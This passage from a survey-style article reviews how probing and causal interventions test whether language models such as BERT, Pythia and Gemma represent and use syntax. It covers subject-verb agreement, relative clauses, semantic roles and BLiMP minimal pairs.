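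Lasri and colleagues then blocked attention to see how information about the noun's number reaches the verb. Stopping the verb from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, even when they did this across a range of layers. Stopping every token from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40 points, so much of the information must travel through other words. These results are good evidence that BERT links a verb to its subject, but they do not show whether it represents the subject as the agent, because passive verbs agree with their subjects too.

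### Replacing one value with another

In "The skater the officers love is happy", the words "the officers love" form a relative clause, a clause that describes a noun. The main verb, "is", has to agree with "skater", which is outside the clause, not with "officers". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) reasoned that if BERT uses the clause boundary, making the verb look as if it were inside the clause should make BERT more likely to predict "are".

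They used iterative nullspace projection to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, which kept information about verb number out of these directions. The training data also used the same words in sentences without a relative clause, such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so the probes could not rely on vocabulary.

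Let each wᵢ be a unit vector pointing towards the states of words inside the clause, and let h_N be what remains of the state h after deleting all eight directions. The two edited states are

h_inside = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

h_outside = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ.

The edit keeps h_N and makes all eight probes give the same prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues set the strength of the edit, α, to 4.

In the 12-layer version of BERT, the edits worked in the middle layers. BERT originally gave the wrong verb form a probability of about 8%. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised this by up to 14 points, at layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences where BERT originally preferred the wrong form, the same edit lowered the probability of that form by up to 16 points.

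The edits had no significant effect where grammar predicts none, such as when both nouns were plural or there was no relative clause. Editing random subspaces caused only very small changes, with no consistent pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly, so part of the representation seems to be shared across constructions. Probes could identify relative clauses at every layer, but only edits to the middle layers had the effects grammar predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the failures at other layers are weaker evidence than the successes, because later layers may process the edited states non-linearly.

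Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, changed grammatical number in causal language models using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a short list of active features from a large set. In Pythia-70M, they found features that were active on plural nouns. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model favour singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it favour plural ones. They measured the effect over 367 pairs of verb forms so that the result would not depend on peculiarities of "is" and "are".

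Features for singular nouns were less effective. The researchers take this as a sign that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

### What else an edit can change

Removing a property can damage other information. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by retraining BERT's output layer with the correct labels as extra input. Its accuracy recovered to 92.7% when part of speech (45 tags) had been removed, but only to 73.8% when the type of dependency link had been removed, so removing link type had also removed other information.

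Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared the original procedure with two that delete far fewer directions. Mean projection takes the average vector for each class, subtracts the average for all the other classes, and deletes the resulting direction. LEACE provably removes all linearly decodable information about the property. Each cell gives word prediction accuracy after targeted removal, then after random removal.

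| Method | Dependency links (%) | Part of speech, 45 classes (%) | Part of speech, 12 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection (240 to 779 directions) | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection (12 to 45 directions) | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE (12 to 45 directions) | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With iterative projection, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With the other methods, targeted removal always did more harm, as one would expect if BERT uses these properties. But the estimated importance of dependency links fell from about 85 points to between 7 and 15, so most of the original effect came from damage to other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one mean-based projection could remove gender information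 about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, with less change to which words were close together.

An edit can also leave some of the property behind. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems with validation probes, which they trained on different sentences from the probes that guided the edits. They edited the subject's number in BERT's masked-verb states. If the edit changes singular to plural, its completeness C is the probability that the validation probe then gives to "plural". A second score, S, measures how little the edit changes a probe's predictions about another noun's number. (They call this selectivity, but it is unrelated to the score from control tasks.) They combine the two as

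reliability = 2CS / (C + S).

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity (S = 1) but no completeness (C = 0), so its reliability is zero. Every method tested gained completeness at the expense of selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Replacement was more reliable than removal at every layer, and the more reliable methods changed BERT's behaviour more. One weakness of these scores is that a validation probe may rely on directions that BERT does not use.

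Edited vectors may also be unlike any that the model normally produces, so if the model then makes a mistake, it may simply be reacting to a strange input. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that repeated projection shrinks a vector towards zero. Removing 738 random directions out of 768 leaves it at about 20% of its original length, since √(30/768) ≈ 0.20. Ravfogel and colleagues' edits instead lengthen the vector, because α = 4 makes it four times as long in each of the eight directions.

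An edit to a feature can have the intended effect even if the model doesn't normally use the feature for that purpose. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that strongly promoted plural verbs when they set it by hand at the last token of phrases like "the men that the dog bites". But when they measured its ordinary strength on the same phrases, it followed the number of the noun inside the relative clause ("dog") rather than that of the main subject ("men"), so the model did not normally use it to make the main verb agree.

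### Why deleting one direction does not test necessity

*Refit the Probe* argues that deleting only the one direction a probe uses does not show whether a model needs the property, because the property is usually still there. Many researchers delete only that direction, then conclude that the model needed the property if it fails and did not need it if it still succeeds.

Suppose a model records a noun's role twice, as h = [y, y], where y is 1 for an agent and −1 for a patient. Deleting the first number breaks a probe that uses only that number, but a new probe can still read the role from [0, y]. If the model's later layers use the first number, the model fails even though the role is still decodable, but if they use the second, it succeeds even if it needs the role.

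*Refit the Probe* used small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. When a probe's direction was deleted, a new probe did as well as the old one in every case checked. In a transformer trained on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. But the bracket models lost up to about a third of their accuracy on the task.

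In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained a small transformer to predict which brackets could come next, then deleted one direction of a probe for nesting depth from its final states. The share of strings with no errors fell to almost zero, while deleting random directions had no effect. This is good evidence that the output layer uses the deleted direction. Singh also concluded that the representation of depth was necessary and that no alternative encoding could compensate, which is the kind of conclusion this work disputes. A model with two copies of the depth would fail in the same way if its output layer read only one of them. Singh would have had to train a new probe after the deletion to find out whether depth was still decodable.

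Deleting directions until linear probes fail is a better test of necessity. *Refit the Probe* did this for the odd-or-even task and a task about reordering three items, with five kinds of model. It measured the loss as

(original accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (original accuracy − chance).

Deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting up to 100 of the 128 dimensions reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The property had seemed unnecessary only because deleting one direction did not remove it.

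In the tenth combination, one trained copy of a model called Mamba was an exception. Deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, with chance at 50%, but the model still solved the task. It therefore did not depend on a linearly decodable answer at that layer, though the answer may have survived in a non-linear form. Complete removal was also harder in larger, pretrained models with 130 to 160 million parameters. Only 4 of 16 attempts brought the probe down to chance, even with up to 256 directions deleted.

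### Agents and patients in three recent models

Ravfogel and colleagues suggested applying their method to semantic roles by making the patient look like the agent. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested roles with a different kind of edit in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They wrote 2,400 sentences in groups of four that cross a noun's role with its position. After each sentence they asked who had performed the action and compared the probabilities of the two nouns. In one group, the log of the ratio p(doctor) / p(lawyer) was:

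| Sentence | Role of "doctor" | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The sign depends on the role and not on which noun comes first, so the model answered correctly all four times.

Dawlah and colleagues then asked where in the hidden states this information lies, focusing on a small subspace that other researchers had linked to what a model can put into words. Each word in the vocabulary has a direction that tends to make the model more likely to produce that word. For each hidden state, they kept the part described by its 16 most active word directions. At the last token of the sentence, they trained linear probes for a noun's role on this verbalisable part, on random subspaces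 of the same size, and on the rest of the hidden state.

| Probe input | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Gemma-3-27B-IT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Everything outside the verbalisable part | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random subspace | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| Verbalisable part | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

The probe clearly decodes the roles from the full state. Neither position alone nor a simple sum of cues for word order and the passive can explain this, because the first noun is the agent in active sentences and the patient in passive ones. The probe could still have relied on local phrases such as "by the doctor". Testing it on a construction missing from its training data, as Denning and colleagues did with their classifier, would help to rule that out.

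The near-perfect scores also apply only to pairs of nouns seen in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on some pairs and tested it on another, accuracy on the full state was 59% to 64% at the noun itself and 28% at the last token. They attribute the last-token result, which is below chance, to the setup of the probe. So the probes had not found a direction that reliably marks agents regardless of the noun. A tensor product representation could produce this result, because it multiplies the agent's role vector by a different word vector for each noun.

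To test whether the models used role directions, the researchers added a vector to the hidden state and checked whether the gap in average log ratio between agent and patient sentences changed. In the example, the average is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. An edit that only makes the model more likely to say "doctor" raises both averages without changing the gap.

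In Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards "agent" raised the log ratio by 0.94 and pushing towards "patient" lowered it by 0.99, while a random direction had almost no effect. But in Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B-IT and Qwen, the gap changed no more than it did when the researchers used the direction for a noun that was not in the sentence. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push gave a score of −0.18 for the change in the gap, compared with −0.22 for the absent noun.

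This is weak evidence that the models do not use role directions. The researchers computed each vector by finding what would make the model name a given noun, then averaging this over sentences where the noun was the agent and sentences where it was the patient. The vector may therefore have encoded the answer "doctor" rather than a role. Even a true role vector would leave the gap unchanged if it shifted both kinds of sentence equally. The editing method also failed a separate check. Replacing "doctor" with "nurse" in the verbalisable part should have changed the answer but barely did in any of the three models.

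Deleting ten word directions at the noun's token gave a clearer result in Gemma-3-27B-IT. Its accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, though it could still identify which person matched a professional description. Deleting a random subspace did almost no harm. The model's answers about roles therefore depended on the verbalisable part at that token, even though a linear probe could barely read roles from that part. Qwen showed no comparable damage. In Gemma-3-12B, role accuracy fell from 88% to 74%, but the result is inconclusive because the comparison task did not meet the researchers' own conditions.

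### Controls for an intervention

An intervention on word roles needs at least four controls:

- **Random directions of equal strength.** Deleting the same number of directions is not always a fair comparison, because a probe's direction may carry much more of the variation between states than a random one does. *Refit the Probe* also used random directions that carried nearly the same amount of variation, to within 20%, and deleting them cost at most 0.4% of task performance. If the edit adds a vector, the random vector should have the same length.
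- **Shuffled labels.** The researcher mixes up the "agent" and "patient" labels, fits the direction again and repeats the edit. If the new direction works as well as the original, the effect comes from something else about the sentences or the fitting procedure.
- **A refitted probe.** After removal, a new probe should do no better than chance on the property. After replacement, it should find the new value. In both cases, probes for other properties should give the same answers as before.
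- **An unrelated task.** The same edit should leave the model able to do something that does not depend on roles, such as recalling which people a sentence mentions. The two tasks should be about equally easy before the edit, since general damage may show up first in the harder one. Dawlah and colleagues required their starting accuracies to be within 2 points of each other.

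## Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

An intervention tests one property in one model at a time, so comparing many models gives a broader check. If probes find the syntax that models rely on, models with higher probe scores should usually make fewer grammatical errors. The most direct comparison so far found no clear link between the two, though it included too few models to rule out a modest one.

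### Scoring minimal pairs

The standard English collection of minimal pairs comes from Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of grammar. This pair tests subject-verb agreement:

- "These casseroles disgust Kayla."
- "These casseroles disgusts Kayla."

A causal model gives a sentence S with words w₁ to w_T the log probability

log P(S) = Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}),

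and passes if the grammatical sentence scores higher. Guessing would pass half the pairs. For a bidirectional model, researchers mask each word in turn and add up the log probabilities of the missing words. Unlike a probe, this test involves no training on grammatical labels.

The first two words are the same in both sentences, so only the probabilities of the verb and the last word can differ. Suppose a model gives "disgust" a probability of 0.002 and "disgusts" 0.001, but gives "Kayla" 0.0001 after "disgust" and 0.0003 after "disgusts". The products are 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, so the model fails because the wrong sentence scores higher, even though the right verb had the higher probability. When Warstadt and colleagues compared only the probabilities at the critical word, average results were similar, but one 2019 model, Transformer-XL, did much better on agreement than it had with whole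 sentences.

They generated the sentences from templates, which keeps length and vocabulary closely matched within a pair. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Implausibility affects both sentences in a pair, so it is less of a problem than the lack of variety.

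In 2019, GPT-2 Large passed 81.5% of the pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual people and 61.2% for a model that predicted each word from the previous four. Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating success as proof of human-like knowledge. The models they tested more or less recognised the error when a question word such as "what" had no gap to fill, but missed it in "Brett knew that many waiters find", where "find" lacks an object. A model that had learned how question words and gaps depend on each other should have caught both errors.

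### Tree scores and BLiMP in 32 models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared BLiMP accuracy with probe scores in 32 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 were causal, 7 were bidirectional, and 4 were T5 models, which have both an encoder and a decoder. The researchers trained three syntactic probes on parsed newspaper sentences:

- the structural probe, scored by UUAS, the share of a tree's links that it recovers;
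- an orthogonal version, which rotates the hidden state and then rescales each dimension;
- a head-word probe, which picks the word that each word depends on, so its score also counts direction.

For each model, they ran the probes on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, then used linear regression to predict the model's accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs from the probe scores.

Better hidden states could raise both probe scores and BLiMP accuracy, so a correlation between the two need not come from syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that predicts distances between non-contextual word vectors, using only pairs of words with the same part of speech. They trained it on the layers they had chosen for the structural and head-word probes. In the table, adjusted R² is the share of variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe score explains, corrected for chance, which can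 make it negative.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

With a slope of 0.133, a 10-point increase in UUAS corresponded to an increase of only 1.3 points in BLiMP accuracy. None of the syntactic probes significantly predicted accuracy, and the only significant result came from a control.

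Agarwal and colleagues then divided BLiMP into 13 areas of grammar and corrected for the number of tests. The structural and orthogonal probes significantly predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves" versus "herself"), with adjusted R² values of 0.27 and 0.36. The head-word probe did not significantly predict accuracy in any area. The control probe, which was not trained on syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well (0.30), so a single significant area is weak evidence. For subject-verb agreement, where one would expect the tree to matter, higher scores on all three syntactic probes were associated with slightly lower accuracy, but not significantly.

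Agarwal and colleagues conclude that linear probes do not predict performance on these tests at all, but 32 models are too few to establish that. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because many of the models belong to the same families. The results rule out a strong link, so a probe score is a poor substitute for testing a model's behaviour, but a moderate link is still possible.

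### Looking only at the relevant link

An overall tree score may also be the wrong predictor, because most links in a sentence are unrelated to the error that a pair tests. A probe can find nearly all the links and still miss the relevant one. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", that link joins "prints" to "aggravate".

Agarwal and colleagues checked such links in four of BLiMP's harder sets, two on agreement and two on question words. In three of them, for most models, the structural probe found the link but the model failed the pair, or the reverse, in 40% to 60% of cases. Two unrelated results would differ about this often if each were a success about half the time. But the rate also depends on how hard each task is. If a probe found 90% of the links and the model passed 40% of the pairs, the results would differ in at least half the cases, however closely related they were.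 A correlation within each model would be more informative.

They also compared each model's UUAS on the pairs it passed and the pairs it failed. UUAS was significantly higher on the passed pairs for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 sets, and for no model in 41 sets. This test also has a weakness, because a model that passes nearly every pair in a set leaves few failures to compare.

The link may be weak partly because the two scores respond to different things. The probes that Diego-Simón and colleagues tested were sensitive to distance and depth but hardly to how predictable the words were, whereas BLiMP scores depend entirely on predictability.

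### Probes for grammaticality

A probe trained to recognise grammatical sentences is closer to what BLiMP tests. Li and Kim scored their grammaticality probe and sentence probability the same way, by checking whether each rated the grammatical sentence in a pair higher. Across 25 models, the probe's score ranged from 13.4 percentage points below probability's to 6.9 points above, and the probe generally did better in larger models. The probe did better on some BLiMP sets in nearly every model, and probability did better on others, so the differences were not random. They recommend treating the two measures as complementary.

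Wang and colleagues found that their probe's scores were only loosely related to sentence probability. Yet giving the probe that probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its judgements, so the hidden states may already contain the information about grammar that probability provides.

These probes can judge grammar more accurately than the models' own probabilities, but that doesn't show that they predict what the models will do. Researchers could test this by checking whether the probe and the model fail on the same pairs, after accounting for each pair's difficulty.

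### Who leaves when John promises?

Another way to make the comparison more direct is to give the probe and the model the same choice on the same sentences. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) did this with control verbs. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Linguists call "tell" an object-control verb and "promise" a subject-control verb, because the missing subject of "leave" is the object of "tell" but the subject of "promise". Choosing the noun nearest to "leave" therefore gives the right answer for "told" but the wrong one for "promised".

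The researchers wrote 48 sentences, with eight of each type in English, Chinese and German. For each sentence, they measured the choice between the two people in three ways:

- **Behaviour:** they asked who was understood to leave and compared the probabilities of the two names. They also asked the model to choose between two paraphrases.
- **Output map:** they multiplied each layer's hidden state by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into word scores, then checked which name scored higher.
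- **Probe:** they trained a logistic regression on the states of the names, the second verb or a combination of these, testing it on one sentence at a time after training on the rest.

The table's first three columns cover all 48 sentences, with behaviour averaged over the two formats. The last two cover only subject control, before and after the researchers removed every sentence with the tested main verb from the probe's training data.

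| Model | Behaviour | Output map, best layer | Probe, best layer | Probe, subject control | Same, new main verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.903 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 0.792 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.972 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.083 |
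| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 0.469 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.306 |

In every model, the probe scored at least as high as the output map, and the output map scored at least as high as behaviour. The widest gap was on subject-control questions in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, where the model's accuracy was 0.250 and the probe's was 0.903. Lu and colleagues interpret such gaps as the model failing to use information it has encoded.

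The numbers are imprecise because there are so few sentences. The accuracy of 0.250 comes from 6 correct answers out of 24, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.45. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but this is the largest of many gaps the researchers calculated.

Choosing the best layer also favours the probe. For the 14B model, the researchers could choose from 200 probes, covering 40 layers and five combinations of states. If these were independent and guessed at random, at least one would get 32 or more of the 48 sentences right about 95% of the time. They are not independent, but luck could produce overall probe scores as high as those for the Gemma models and Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, though not scores above 0.9. The output map is also scored at its best layer, while behaviour is scored without any such choice, so part of the ordering comes from the scoring.

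A probe's high score might come from memorising verbs. In these sentences, the main verb alone determines whether the answer is the first or second person mentioned, so a probe can succeed by recognising "promised" and learning from its labels which person goes with it. When the main verb was missing from the training data, the probe that had scored 0.903 fell to 0.472, about chance. Only the 14B model's probe kept its accuracy.

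This test is harsh because all eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb, *versprach*. Removing it leaves only object-control sentences in German, so a probe that picks up on the language will tend to give the wrong answer. That may help explain why some scores are far below chance. Even so, the most extreme gap no longer looks like good evidence that the model encoded the answer.

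The 14B model is a better candidate for unused knowledge because its probe worked on new verbs, but it answered only 0.583 of the subject-control paraphrase questions correctly. Most of this apparent failure seems to come from how Lu and colleagues asked the questions. When they presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, the model's accuracy rose to between 0.938 and 0.958, depending on the format. The small model improved too, to between 0.500 and 0.646, but remained well below its probe's score.

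The researchers also edited hidden states. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, pushing the states along the probe's direction corrected none of the wrong answers. They then copied in states from other sentences of the same type. States from sentences the model had answered correctly fixed more of its wrong subject-control answers than states from sentences it had answered wrongly. The difference was 37 percentage points at the most effective layer, which came ten layers after the probe's best one. The later states therefore contain something that affects the answer, but the probe's direction does not seem to capture it.

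### What 337 articles report

Comparisons like these are rare. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) systematically reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, published up to July 2025. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they recorded, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. In the 56 studies that identified where probes worked best, the most common answer was the middle layers, though the reviewers call the line between "middle" and "upper" somewhat subjective.

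The probing success rate differed little between areas of grammar, but accuracy on BLiMP differed clearly. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for areas that depend more on meaning, such as argument structure and quantifiers. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that successful probing does not reliably measure how well a model represents or uses syntax. The mismatch doesn't show this on its own, because their coding counts a study as a success whether its probe barely beat a baseline or made almost no errors, which could hide real differences between areas.

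Publication bias probably inflates the 85%, but only severe bias would overturn it. If studies with mixed or negative results were half as likely to be published as successful ones, the true success rate would be about 74%. For the true rate to be 50%, they would have to be about a sixth as likely. A more serious problem, which publishing every failed study would not fix, is that a study can count as a success even when its probe relied on word identity or position.

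The evidence also comes from a narrow range of languages and models. English was the only language tested in 69% of the articles, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. High probe scores for English or BERT may not carry over to languages with freer word order or to the causal models in wide use today. Only 19% of the studies used interventions, so most of them cannot show whether models use the information that probes detect.

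### Two readings of a gap

When a probe succeeds and the model fails, the model may contain information it does not use, or the probe may have learned from its labels something the model never computed. For example, a model might identify Mary as the one leaving in "John promised Mary to leave", while a probe on its states correctly identifies John.

Testing a probe on verbs left out of its training helps to show whether the model's states encode the grammatical relation or the probe has learned the rule itself. If a probe trained without "promise" still outputs "John", the states must contain something that subject-control verbs share. If it succeeds only on verbs from its training, it has probably learned the rule itself. An equally good score on a model with random weights, or a need for many labelled examples, would also suggest that the probe learned the rule.

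Changing the question can also be informative. If the model answers "John" when the options appear in the other order, or after a few examples with different verbs, it probably already had the information. If it still fails, the result is harder to interpret because it fits both readings.

An edit along the probe's direction that has no effect is also inconclusive, because the model may lack the information or may have it without using it. A successful edit is more informative. If moving the state towards "first person leaves" corrects the answer for verbs that were not used to find the direction, and random edits of the same size do not, then later layers can use that information. The original error would then suggest that the signal was too weak or arrived too late. Removing the direction, as in amnesic probing, is more informative on sentences the model already gets right, because the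 removal can make those answers wrong.

In some BLiMP sets, however, sentence probability picks the grammatical sentence more reliably than Li and Kim's probe does. A model might get such pairs right by relying on common word sequences, or by using grammatical information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The first explanation would be less likely if the model also succeeded on pairs with rare words and a misleading noun before the verb. A more flexible probe that succeeded on new constructions would support the second.
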